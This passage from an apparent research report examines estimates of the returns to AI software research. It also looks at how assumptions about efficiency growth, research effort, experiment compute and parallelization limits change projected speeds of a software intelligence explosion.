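| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition, adjusted by judgement | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Four efficiency estimates and lab staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

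The estimates cluster around 1 to 2, but they share data and methods. Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's vision estimate, and Ho and Whitfill use the same approach that Epoch AI used for it.

### What counts as research effort

The estimate of $r$ is as sensitive to the growth of research effort as to the growth of software, but the former has received much less attention. Even figures for the same company differ. Ho and Whitfill put the growth of OpenAI's staff since November 2022 at 0.85 log points (2.3×) a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, cite an Epoch AI figure of 1.6× a year.

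| Measure of research effort | Log points per year | $r$ at 3× a year | $r$ at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 0.21 | 5.3 | 11.1 |
| OpenAI staff, at 1.6× a year | 0.47 | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Staff at leading labs | 0.86 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| OpenAI staff and experiment compute | 1.15 | 0.96 | 2.0 |

A count of lab staff leaves out everyone else whose ideas the labs use. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, a transformer component whose design owes a lot to computer vision research. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the labs, so including it would raise $r$. But an explosion inside one company wouldn't increase the number of academics. If their ideas are an important input, the company's AI researchers would have to do the academics' work, and an estimate of $r$ that includes academics would be too high for that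 company.

Headcounts can also overstate growth in research effort, because they include people who don't do research. If a lab has hired salespeople faster than researchers, for example, the ratio understates $r$.

Modellers also often divide growth rates from different periods. The 3× figure is an average over 2012 to 2023, while the lab staff figures begin in late 2022, when hiring took off. Suppose research effort grew only 0.5 log points a year over the longer period. Dividing 1.10 by 0.5 would give an $r$ of 2.2, compared with 1.28 from the mismatched figures. Tadepalli acknowledges a similar mismatch in his estimate, because his inference data cover only April 2024 to November 2025.

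In his Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho says that replacing a yearly efficiency factor of 3× with 10× should raise estimates of $r$ several-fold. If growth in research effort stays the same, the change would raise estimates by a factor of 2.1, because $r$ depends on the logarithm of the yearly factor.

### Progress that came from bigger training runs

The formula attributes all measured software progress to researchers. If some of it came from using the same methods in larger training runs, the estimate of $r$ is too high. Ho makes this argument in his essay, citing the experiments in which the transformer's advantage over older networks grew with compute. He says existing models of a software intelligence explosion attribute progress to researchers alone or to researchers and their experimental compute, and that none he knows of includes the growth of training runs.

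The correction could move $r$ across the threshold. With research effort growing 0.86 log points a year, the rates Forethought calculated from an early version of those experiments give an $r$ of 1.45 at the compute frontier and 0.73 at a fixed $10^{18}$ FLOP. Davidson and Houlden's adjustment for fixed hardware, from 3 to 1.7, is proportionally almost as large, but they based it on two image recognition studies that used different methods.

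The $r$ of 0.10 in the earlier table, by contrast, is too low, because it excludes even the advantage that the transformer had when researchers introduced it.

Ho describes several ways that automated researchers might get around a training-compute bottleneck:

- They could find methods that scale unusually well and already help a lot at today's largest scale, even if they look unimpressive in small tests.
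- They could find many improvements that work equally well at every scale.
- They could improve the data, for example by building better environments for reinforcement learning.

Ho suspects that the first two routes are hard, since human researchers would otherwise have taken them already. This objection is weaker for the data route, where developers have recently made rapid gains. He thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before studying the evidence, though he doesn't rule it out. He puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15%.

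*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) also provides some evidence that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate.

### Compute for experiments

Even an idea that works at today's scale needs testing, and the stock of chips for experiments stays fixed in a software intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill included this by treating research effort as a combination of staff and experiment compute:

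$$R = K^{\varepsilon} L^{1-\varepsilon}$$

Here $K$ is compute, $L$ is labour and $\varepsilon$ is the weight on compute. They set $\varepsilon$ at about two thirds, based on OpenAI's research spending. OpenAI's compute spending grew 1.3 log points a year and its staff 0.85, so research effort grew about 1.15 log points a year. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year, or 1.10 log points, then $r$ is 1.10/1.15, or 0.96.

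But AI can supply only the labour. With compute fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by a third of a doubling, so $r$ has to be above 3 for progress to accelerate. Equivalently, $(1-\varepsilon)r$ has to be above 1, and it is 0.32. Software progress of 10× a year would raise it only to 0.67. Under these assumptions, reaching 1 would take progress of about 32× a year.

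For the same reason, Davidson and Houlden lower $r$ by only a quarter, from 4 to 3. They argue that the most important experiments use about as much compute as the largest training runs, and that labs haven't been able to run more of these experiments because training runs have grown along with the stock of chips. They also think post-training research depends less on large experiments. Whether a model predicts an explosion can depend on whether $r$ is reduced by a quarter or by two thirds.

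Whitfill, Snodin and Becker go further and leave out labour. In their model, growth in experiment compute drives all algorithmic progress, so a software-only explosion is impossible however high the returns are. They present this as a simplification that applies only if compute is the main constraint or until an explosion begins. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, their model predicts that AI will complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033, compared with 2029 if past trends continue.

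They tested part of the model by comparing different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In both families, the length of the tasks a model can complete rose smoothly with training compute. This supports their assumption about the value of larger training runs, but the comparison didn't test whether experiments or researchers produce better algorithms.

In an appendix, they add human labour and find that halving the growth of compute would slow progress by about 45% instead of 50%. The calculation gives labour the weight of 0.67 that Ho and Whitfill gave to compute, and swapping the weights would bring the result even closer to 50%. The forecast is about human researchers, whose numbers grow fairly slowly, so it doesn't show what would happen if labour suddenly became a thousand times more abundant.

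### Can labour replace compute?

How much extra labour helps when compute is fixed depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily researchers can use more of one input in place of the other. A high $\sigma$ would mean that careful thought can replace many experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derived what an explosion would require in each case:

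| Substitution between labour and compute | Condition for an explosion with fixed compute |
|---|---|
| Easy ($\sigma$ above 1) | $r$ above 1 |
| Intermediate ($\sigma$ equal to 1) | $r$ above $1/(1-\varepsilon)$, or 3 if compute has two thirds of the weight |
| Hard ($\sigma$ below 1) | New ideas get easier to find as software improves |

They consider the last condition fairly implausible, since it would allow an explosion even with a constant number of human researchers.

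To estimate $\sigma$, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If labs responded by greatly increasing compute per employee, the two inputs are probably easy to substitute. This comparison gave a $\sigma$ of 2.58, in which case the usual threshold of 1 would still apply.

Whitfill and Wu then considered a different input, the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models. Cheaper chips don't necessarily allow more of these experiments, because the models keep growing. After adding training compute to the regression, they estimated $\sigma$ at −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

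Neither estimate is strong evidence. Both rest on 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption makes the −0.10 estimate especially doubtful. The regression's dependent variable is research compute per employee, which under the assumption equals training compute divided by three times the number of employees. Training compute is also one of the explanatory variables, so part of any close fit results from the assumption.

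The assumption also holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant for the whole decade. If extra staff had added nothing without more such experiments, research effort would have stayed constant while software kept improving. That is hard to reconcile with ideas getting harder to find. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the share of compute going to research has changed.

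A milder bottleneck would limit the speed-up without making extra labour useless. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a case equivalent to a $\sigma$ of about 0.83 and calculates that an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. Progress couldn't accelerate forever, but a decade's worth of software progress would still take only four months.

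Eth and Davidson give several reasons why compute might be less of a constraint than these models suggest. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments of a given size. AI researchers could also catch bugs before a run starts, stop failing runs early and learn more from each result. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, so small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. But if every software improvement goes into making the largest models more capable, the experiments needed to study them also become larger, as Whitfill and Wu's experiment-based model assumes. In that model, AI could overcome the compute bottleneck only by steadily improving at predicting the results of large runs from small ones.

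### Limits to parallel research

Some research takes time no matter how many researchers and chips are available. Training a leading model takes months, and each generation of AI may have to wait for the previous one. Eth and Davidson point out that this need not stop an explosion if training gets faster. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs can fit into 20 months. But shorter runs use up some of the efficiency gains that would otherwise produce better models. Davidson estimates that retraining would make the period between full automation and strongly superhuman AI one to three times as long.

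The standard law of motion has no such limit. The exponent $\lambda$ makes each additional researcher less useful, but enough researchers can still produce any rate of progress. With $\lambda$ at 0.4, a trillion times as much research effort would speed up software progress 63,000-fold. Software efficiency that now doubles every 7.6 months would double about every five minutes, which is less time than many experiments take to run.

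In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) therefore adds a limit on how much research effort can be useful at once. The limit depends on what he calls parallelization technology, the tools for dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results. One example is a system that lets teams of AI agents work together. Better technology can raise the limit, but developing it is itself research.

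If this technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual result holds and an $r$ above 1 leads to an explosion. If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the software level, the explosion still happens, but later. If it grows only exponentially, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. In Trammell's model, an explosion is still impossible with $r$ below 1 but is no longer guaranteed when $r$ exceeds 1.

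Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share results instantly. That could allow a large one-time jump in useful research effort. But copies of one model tend to share its biases, so a thousand of them may explore fewer ideas than a thousand people would. He also notes that AI could speed up research by getting smarter as well as more numerous, and his limit applies mainly to adding more researchers.

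We can learn little about where the limit lies from past growth rates, because human research teams have never grown nearly as fast as a population of AI researchers could. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making NanoGPT train more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much those tools raise the limit. Because NanoGPT trains very quickly, the experiment would be a better test of coordination than of the delays caused by training runs that last for months.

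## How much the assumed rate changes projected takeoff speed

A takeoff model can use the measured efficiency rate both as the starting speed of software progress and to estimate $r$. The rate's effect on projected takeoff speed can be far larger through $r$ than through the starting speed.

### A worked example

Suppose AI takes over all the research at a company with a fixed stock of chips. Software progress immediately becomes $f$ times as fast, and from then on research effort rises in proportion to the software level $S$. If doubling research effort doubles the pace of progress ($\lambda = 1$) and software has no ceiling, the usual law of motion becomes

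$$\frac{dS}{dt} = f g\, S^{1+a}, \qquad a = 1 - \frac{1}{r}$$

where $g$ is the rate of software progress before automation, in log points per year. Starting from $S = 1$, the time it takes to make software $K$ times better is

$$T = \frac{1 - K^{-a}}{a f g}$$

Take a 100,000-fold improvement, which Anson Ho gives about a 15% chance of happening within a year. Let $f$ be 8, the median guess in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, and let research effort have been growing by 0.86 log points a year. If software was improving 3× a year, the calculation goes like this:

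1. $g$ is 1.10, so $r$ is 1.10/0.86, or 1.28, and $a$ is 0.217.
2. $K^{-a}$ is 0.082, which makes the numerator 0.918.
3. The denominator is 0.217 × 8 × 1.10, or 1.91.
4. $T$ is 0.48 years, just under six months.

The table repeats this for two other rates. The last column changes only the starting speed and leaves $r$ at 1.28.

| Software improvement per year before automation | Recalculated $r$ | Time with recalculated $r$ | Time with $r$ at 1.28 |
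|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.81 | 11 years | 9 months |
| 3× | 1.28 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 10× | 2.68 | 1 month | 3 months |

These times are illustrations, not forecasts. If $r$ stays the same, raising the assumed rate from 2× to 10× a year makes improvement 3.3 times faster, the ratio of the two rates in log points. If $r$ changes too, improvement becomes about 130 times faster. Most of that difference comes from the 2× case, where $r$ is below 1 and progress slows with every doubling. By the time software is 100,000 times better, it is improving half as fast as before automation in the 2× case and nearly 100 times as fast in the 3× case. Eth and Davidson think cases like the 2× one are less likely, because they find that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown.

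Setting $\lambda$ to 1 exaggerates the differences between the projections. Davidson and Houlden use a median of 0.3 for the equivalent exponent, to allow for duplicated work and for the compute that experiments need. Replacing $a$ with $0.3a$ in the formula and recalculating $r$ each time gives 3.2 years at 2×, 11 months at 3× and 3 months at 10×. The slowest case now takes 13 times as long as the fastest, down from 130 times, because a weaker response to research effort dampens both acceleration and slowdown.

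Whether to recalculate $r$ depends on why the rate changed. If better measurement shows that software had already been improving 10× a year, the same researchers achieved more than modellers thought, and $r$ should rise. But if progress sped up because companies hired more researchers, the higher rate provides little information about $r$. The same is true of a temporary burst, such as a company releasing two years of research at once.

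### Measuring takeoff in years of recent progress

Davidson and Houlden estimate a roughly 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress at least three years of AI progress, measured at the recent pace, into one year or less, and a roughly 20% chance that it would compress ten. They assume that software accounts for half of recent progress, so matching three years of total progress through software alone would require six years' worth of software progress.

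In these units, the starting rate cancels. $Y$ years of recent software progress make software $K = e^{gY}$ times better. If the pace stays constant after automation, this takes

$$T = \frac{\ln K}{f g} = \frac{gY}{fg} = \frac{Y}{f}$$

At eight times the usual speed, six years of software progress takes nine months, whether the usual rate of improvement is 2× or 10× a year. A higher rate shortens each doubling, but six years of progress then includes more doublings.

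The cancellation is exact only if $r$ is 1. When $r$ is above 1, the pace increases with every doubling, so having more doublings in a year of progress shortens the projected time. With $r$ at 1.28 and the exponent at 0.3, six years of software progress takes 7.9 months at an assumed rate of 2× a year, 7.3 months at 3× and 5.9 months at 10×. These times vary much less than those for a fixed 100,000-fold target.

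The headline results are fairly insensitive to Davidson and Houlden's assumed rate, a doubling of software every three months. They started from Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months, shortened it to six to include post-training, then halved it because they count software in equivalent AI workers and think capability gains are worth more than extra copies. If software doubled every six months instead, six years of software progress would take 7.4 months rather than 6.1 at their median values, ignoring the ceiling.

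The assumed rate still affects how many years of progress fit under the ceiling, though. They convert their ceiling of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude into 6 to 16 years of progress by assuming that effective compute has grown 10× a year. If physical compute grew 4.5× a year and software 10×, effective compute grew 45× a year. Then even 16 orders of magnitude would be only 9.7 years of progress, and ten years of progress could not happen in one year however high $r$ was. A higher measured rate therefore makes a given number of years of progress harder to reach, unless the estimate of the ceiling also rises.

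One published variant of the model gives some idea of how much $r$ and the ceiling matter. It starts before full automation and lets AI's contribution build up gradually. It also raises the median $r$ from 1.2 to 1.7 and moves the ceiling three orders of magnitude further away. The chance of compressing ten years of progress into one rises from 17% to 32%, while the chance of compressing three years into one rises only from 56% to 59%.

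### Tadepalli's two conditions

In an October 2026 paper, Tadepalli asks whether progress would keep accelerating at all. He models AI research as a collection of tasks, some of which only humans can do. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks. He holds the numbers of researchers and chips fixed. He also treats the tasks as complements, so extra work on one can't fully make up for too little on another.

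If efficiency improves but capability doesn't, the human-only tasks hold everything up. With an unlimited supply of AI workers, research output can rise only to

$$\bar R = L\,(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

where $L$ is the number of human researchers, $\alpha$ is the share of tasks AI can do, and $\sigma$ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. At Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for $\sigma$, output can reach about six times the human-only level when AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times when it can do 90%.

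If capability improves but efficiency doesn't, the same amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks. Total research can't exceed the work that humans and chips can supply, so progress eventually slows as ideas get harder to find.

An explosion therefore requires both of these ratios to be above 1:

$$r_E = \frac{g_\nu}{g_R}, \qquad r_C = \frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}$$

The efficiency returns, $r_E$, are the familiar $r$, calculated from the growth of inference efficiency. The capability returns, $r_C$, depend on how fast METR's time horizon (the length of task that AI completes half the time) is growing. They also depend on the share of that growth due to software ($s$) and an index of how quickly the remaining human work shrinks as tasks get longer ($k$).

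| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Inference efficiency growth, $g_\nu$ | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 |
| Research staff growth, $g_R$ | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 |
| Time horizon growth, $g_h$ | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 |
| Software's share of horizon growth, $s$ | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 |
| Task-length index, $k$ | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
| Substitution between tasks, $\sigma$ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

The growth rates are in log points per year. At the baseline, $r_E$ is 1.07 and $r_C$ is 3.45. The capability figure, $r_C$, depends on $k$, which Tadepalli estimated from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. If he includes every task over an hour, the estimate of $k$ falls from 1.31 to 0.52, which would still leave $r_C$ at about 1.4 with the other inputs unchanged.

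### What decides the simulations

Tadepalli drew the six inputs at random 200,000 times. The 95% interval for the capability returns was 0.60 to 8.22, much wider than the 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency returns.

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so there is an explosion | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
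| Neither holds | 7% |

He warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, because its returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws.

Explosions occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Based on the published distribution, the slowest fifth covers rates below about 1.9× a year and the fastest covers rates above about 3.6×. In the fastest fifth, efficiency grows faster than even the highest assumed growth of research staff, so the efficiency condition always holds. The 15% of these draws without an explosion fail because of capability.

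Nearly all of the rate's effect therefore occurs between 1.9× and 3.6× a year, while published estimates of efficiency gains run from below 2× to 60×. Anson Ho's best guess for recent training efficiency is 10× a year, and only about 1% of the draws have a rate that high or higher. Someone who thought inference efficiency was also improving that fast, and accepted the rest of the model, would expect an explosion in about 85% of cases.

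The rate's 45% share of the uncertainty comes from a standard variance calculation that counts an explosion as 1 and no explosion as 0. The variance of the outcome across all draws is about 0.25, and learning the efficiency rate exactly would reduce it by 45% on average. Learning the other five inputs together would reduce it by 24%. The remaining 31% depends on how the rate combines with the other inputs. For example, a rate of 2.5× a year is fast enough for an explosion if research staff grew slowly but not if they grew quickly, so learning only one of the two wouldn't settle the outcome.

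These shares depend on the assumed ranges. The growth of research staff accounts for 11% of the uncertainty partly because its range is narrow, from 0.64 to 1.15 log points a year. Other measures of research effort grow by as little as 0.21 log points a year. A range from 0.21 to 1.15 would spread the efficiency returns slightly more than the range of efficiency rates does, so the growth of research effort might matter about as much as the efficiency rate.

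Tadepalli also draws the inputs independently, although two of them depend on software progress. He calculates software's share of time horizon growth by comparing algorithmic progress of 1.27 log points a year with compute growth of 4.5× a year. If algorithms had improved by only 0.09 log points a year, that share would be 6% instead of 46%, and capability returns would fall to about 0.4. Slow software progress should therefore make both conditions more likely to fail. Linking the inputs would raise the 49% somewhat, because the conditions would hold or fail together more often, but not above 56%, the share of draws in which the efficiency condition holds.

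An explosion in this model also doesn't have to be fast. Tadepalli points out that a policy lowering the efficiency returns by about 6%, from 2.5× to 2.4× a year, would rule out endless acceleration at the baseline. But it would do little to slow the first two years. In the worked example, with the exponent at 0.3, the time for a 100,000-fold improvement would lengthen only from 17 months to 20.

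### Testing the pooled efficiency rate

The baseline rate of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates:

| Evidence | Log points per year | Yearly factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference prices for open-weight models | 1.17 | 3.2× | 1/2 |
| Pre-training compute for language models | 0.99 | 2.7× | 1/6 |
| Training compute for image recognition | 0.92 | 2.5× | 1/6 |
| Language-model gains that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 1.09× | 1/6 |

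Tadepalli gives the price estimate half the weight because it's the only one that measures inference efficiency. It covers few models and a short period, whereas the other estimates cover about a decade, so he doesn't rely on it entirely.

The lowest estimate uses the first version of the training experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. Their later revision still gives 0.09, because it only changes the part of the gain that doesn't depend on scale from about 2.6-fold to 2.7-fold.

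The main problem is that this estimate leaves out even the transformer's initial advantage. Forethought's rate at a fixed $10^{18}$ FLOP includes that advantage and is about 0.63. The next table shows how the treatment of this one estimate affects the result. The last column is approximated from Tadepalli's published distributions and reproduces his 56%.

| Treatment of the 0.09 estimate | Average rate | Efficiency returns | Draws meeting the efficiency condition |
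|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 1.08 | 1.26 | 70% |
| Replaced by 0.63 | 1.01 | 1.17 | 64% |
| One sixth of the weight, as published | 0.92 | 1.07 | 56% |
| Same weight as each of the others | 0.79 | 0.92 | 42% |
| Half the weight | 0.59 | 0.68 | 17% |

The baseline falls below the threshold once the 0.09 estimate has more than about 23% of the weight. There's a case for replacing that estimate, since a company wouldn't lose the transformer's existing advantage when its compute stopped growing. But the other three estimates may include gains from larger training runs, so leaving it out could make the average too high.

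Tadepalli's method of combining the estimates also hides how much they disagree, because it averages the uncertainty within each source and ignores the 13-fold gap between the lowest and highest rates. One could instead pick one of the four sources for each draw, according to its weight, and then draw from that source's own range. The efficiency condition then holds in about 57% of draws, almost the same as with his method. However, it always fails in a sixth of the draws and holds in 69% of the rest, so the overall figure depends more on which kind of progress counts than on how precisely anyone has measured it.

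### Leaving out experiment compute

Tadepalli includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute for their experiments, and he describes the paper as a theory of AI labour, not a complete account. Only the upper end of his range for research effort, 1.15 log points a year, includes experiment compute. With that value, the efficiency returns would be 0.80 at the baseline, and the efficiency condition would hold in about 29% of draws.

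That adjustment covers only the past, when experiment compute was growing. If experiment compute is fixed, an explosion requires software progress of about 32× a year under Ho and Whitfill's assumptions, and virtually none of Tadepalli's draws are that fast. If labour could easily replace experiments, the usual threshold would still apply. The same efficiency rates can therefore produce an explosion in about half of the draws or in almost none, depending on how easily labour can replace experiments, which cannot be determined by measuring those rates.

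### Runs of the larger models

Davidson's best guess in his 2023 Open Philanthropy report on the Full Takeoff Model is that going from 20% to full automation of cognitive tasks requires 10,000 times as much effective compute. In a simplified version of the model without AI automation, effective compute in the largest training run grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so the transition takes eight years. Software contributes only 0.13 orders of magnitude of that annual growth. If it contributed 3× a year instead, the transition would take just under five years, and at 10× a year it would take about three.

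In the full model, automation speeds up progress, and the median transition across 10,000 simulations takes 2.9 years, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 12.5 years. The low starting rate still shows in these runs. Software's median doubling time is 2.4 years when full automation is five years away, 1.2 years when it is two years away, and 0.2 years when it is one year away. At today's measured rate of 3× a year, software doubles every 0.63 years, a pace the median simulation doesn't reach until the last two years before full automation.

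Davidson also varied each input from a conservative to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The returns to software research ranked fourth in importance for takeoff speed, behind the compute needed for full automation, the 10,000-fold gap and the penalty for parallel research. The starting rate of software progress isn't among the seven inputs he lists as most important, which fits the worked example, where $r$ matters more than starting speed. These results concern what AI could do. The full *Takeoff speeds report* treats AI's actual effect on the world separately, since regulation and slow adoption could delay that effect.

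According to the AI Futures Project, the Full Takeoff Model originally predicted full automation of cognitive work around 2040, but gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated with newer data showing faster growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency. Because both inputs changed together, the update doesn't isolate the effect of the efficiency rate.

GATE responds less to the starting rate, because it keeps its estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find. To see the software equation on its own, hold research spending constant and remove the ceiling. After $t$ years the software level is then

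$$S = (1 + 0.32\, g\, t)^{1/0.32}$$

In GATE, software improves 10-fold over five years if the starting rate is the default of about 2× a year, 24-fold if it is 3×, and 125-fold if it is 10×. If those yearly rates stayed constant, the gains would be about 33-fold, 243-fold and 100,000-fold. GATE's diminishing returns reduce the gap between the 3× and 10× cases from about 400-fold to fivefold. Raising the starting rate without changing the exponents would therefore show only part of the gain that a higher rate might imply.

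In the AI Futures Model, the time from automated coding to superintelligence is most sensitive to how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. The growth rate of software efficiency in 2024 matters less, but it is among the inputs that can lengthen this period beyond six and a half years. With Eli Lifland's settings, superintelligence follows automated coding within a year in 26% of simulations and within three years in 43%. Lifland's own forecasts are higher, at 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and production.

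In 38% of the AI Futures Project's simulations, better research taste alone would make each doubling of research speed come faster than the last. In the median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last. The result depends on whether taste improves fast enough to offset ideas getting harder to find, and a higher assumed efficiency rate changes the estimates of both. It implies that past research produced more doublings of software efficiency, so ideas look easier to find, but also that past gains in taste took more doublings of effective compute, so taste looks slower to improve.

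If the forecasters estimated the forces for and against acceleration from the same history, the balance between them would depend on software's share of effective compute growth. Raising the assumed rate of algorithmic efficiency gains from 3× to 10× a year increases that share from 42% to 60%, which would shift the balance towards acceleration by a factor of 1.4. But the same change multiplies the usual estimate of $r$ by 2.1.
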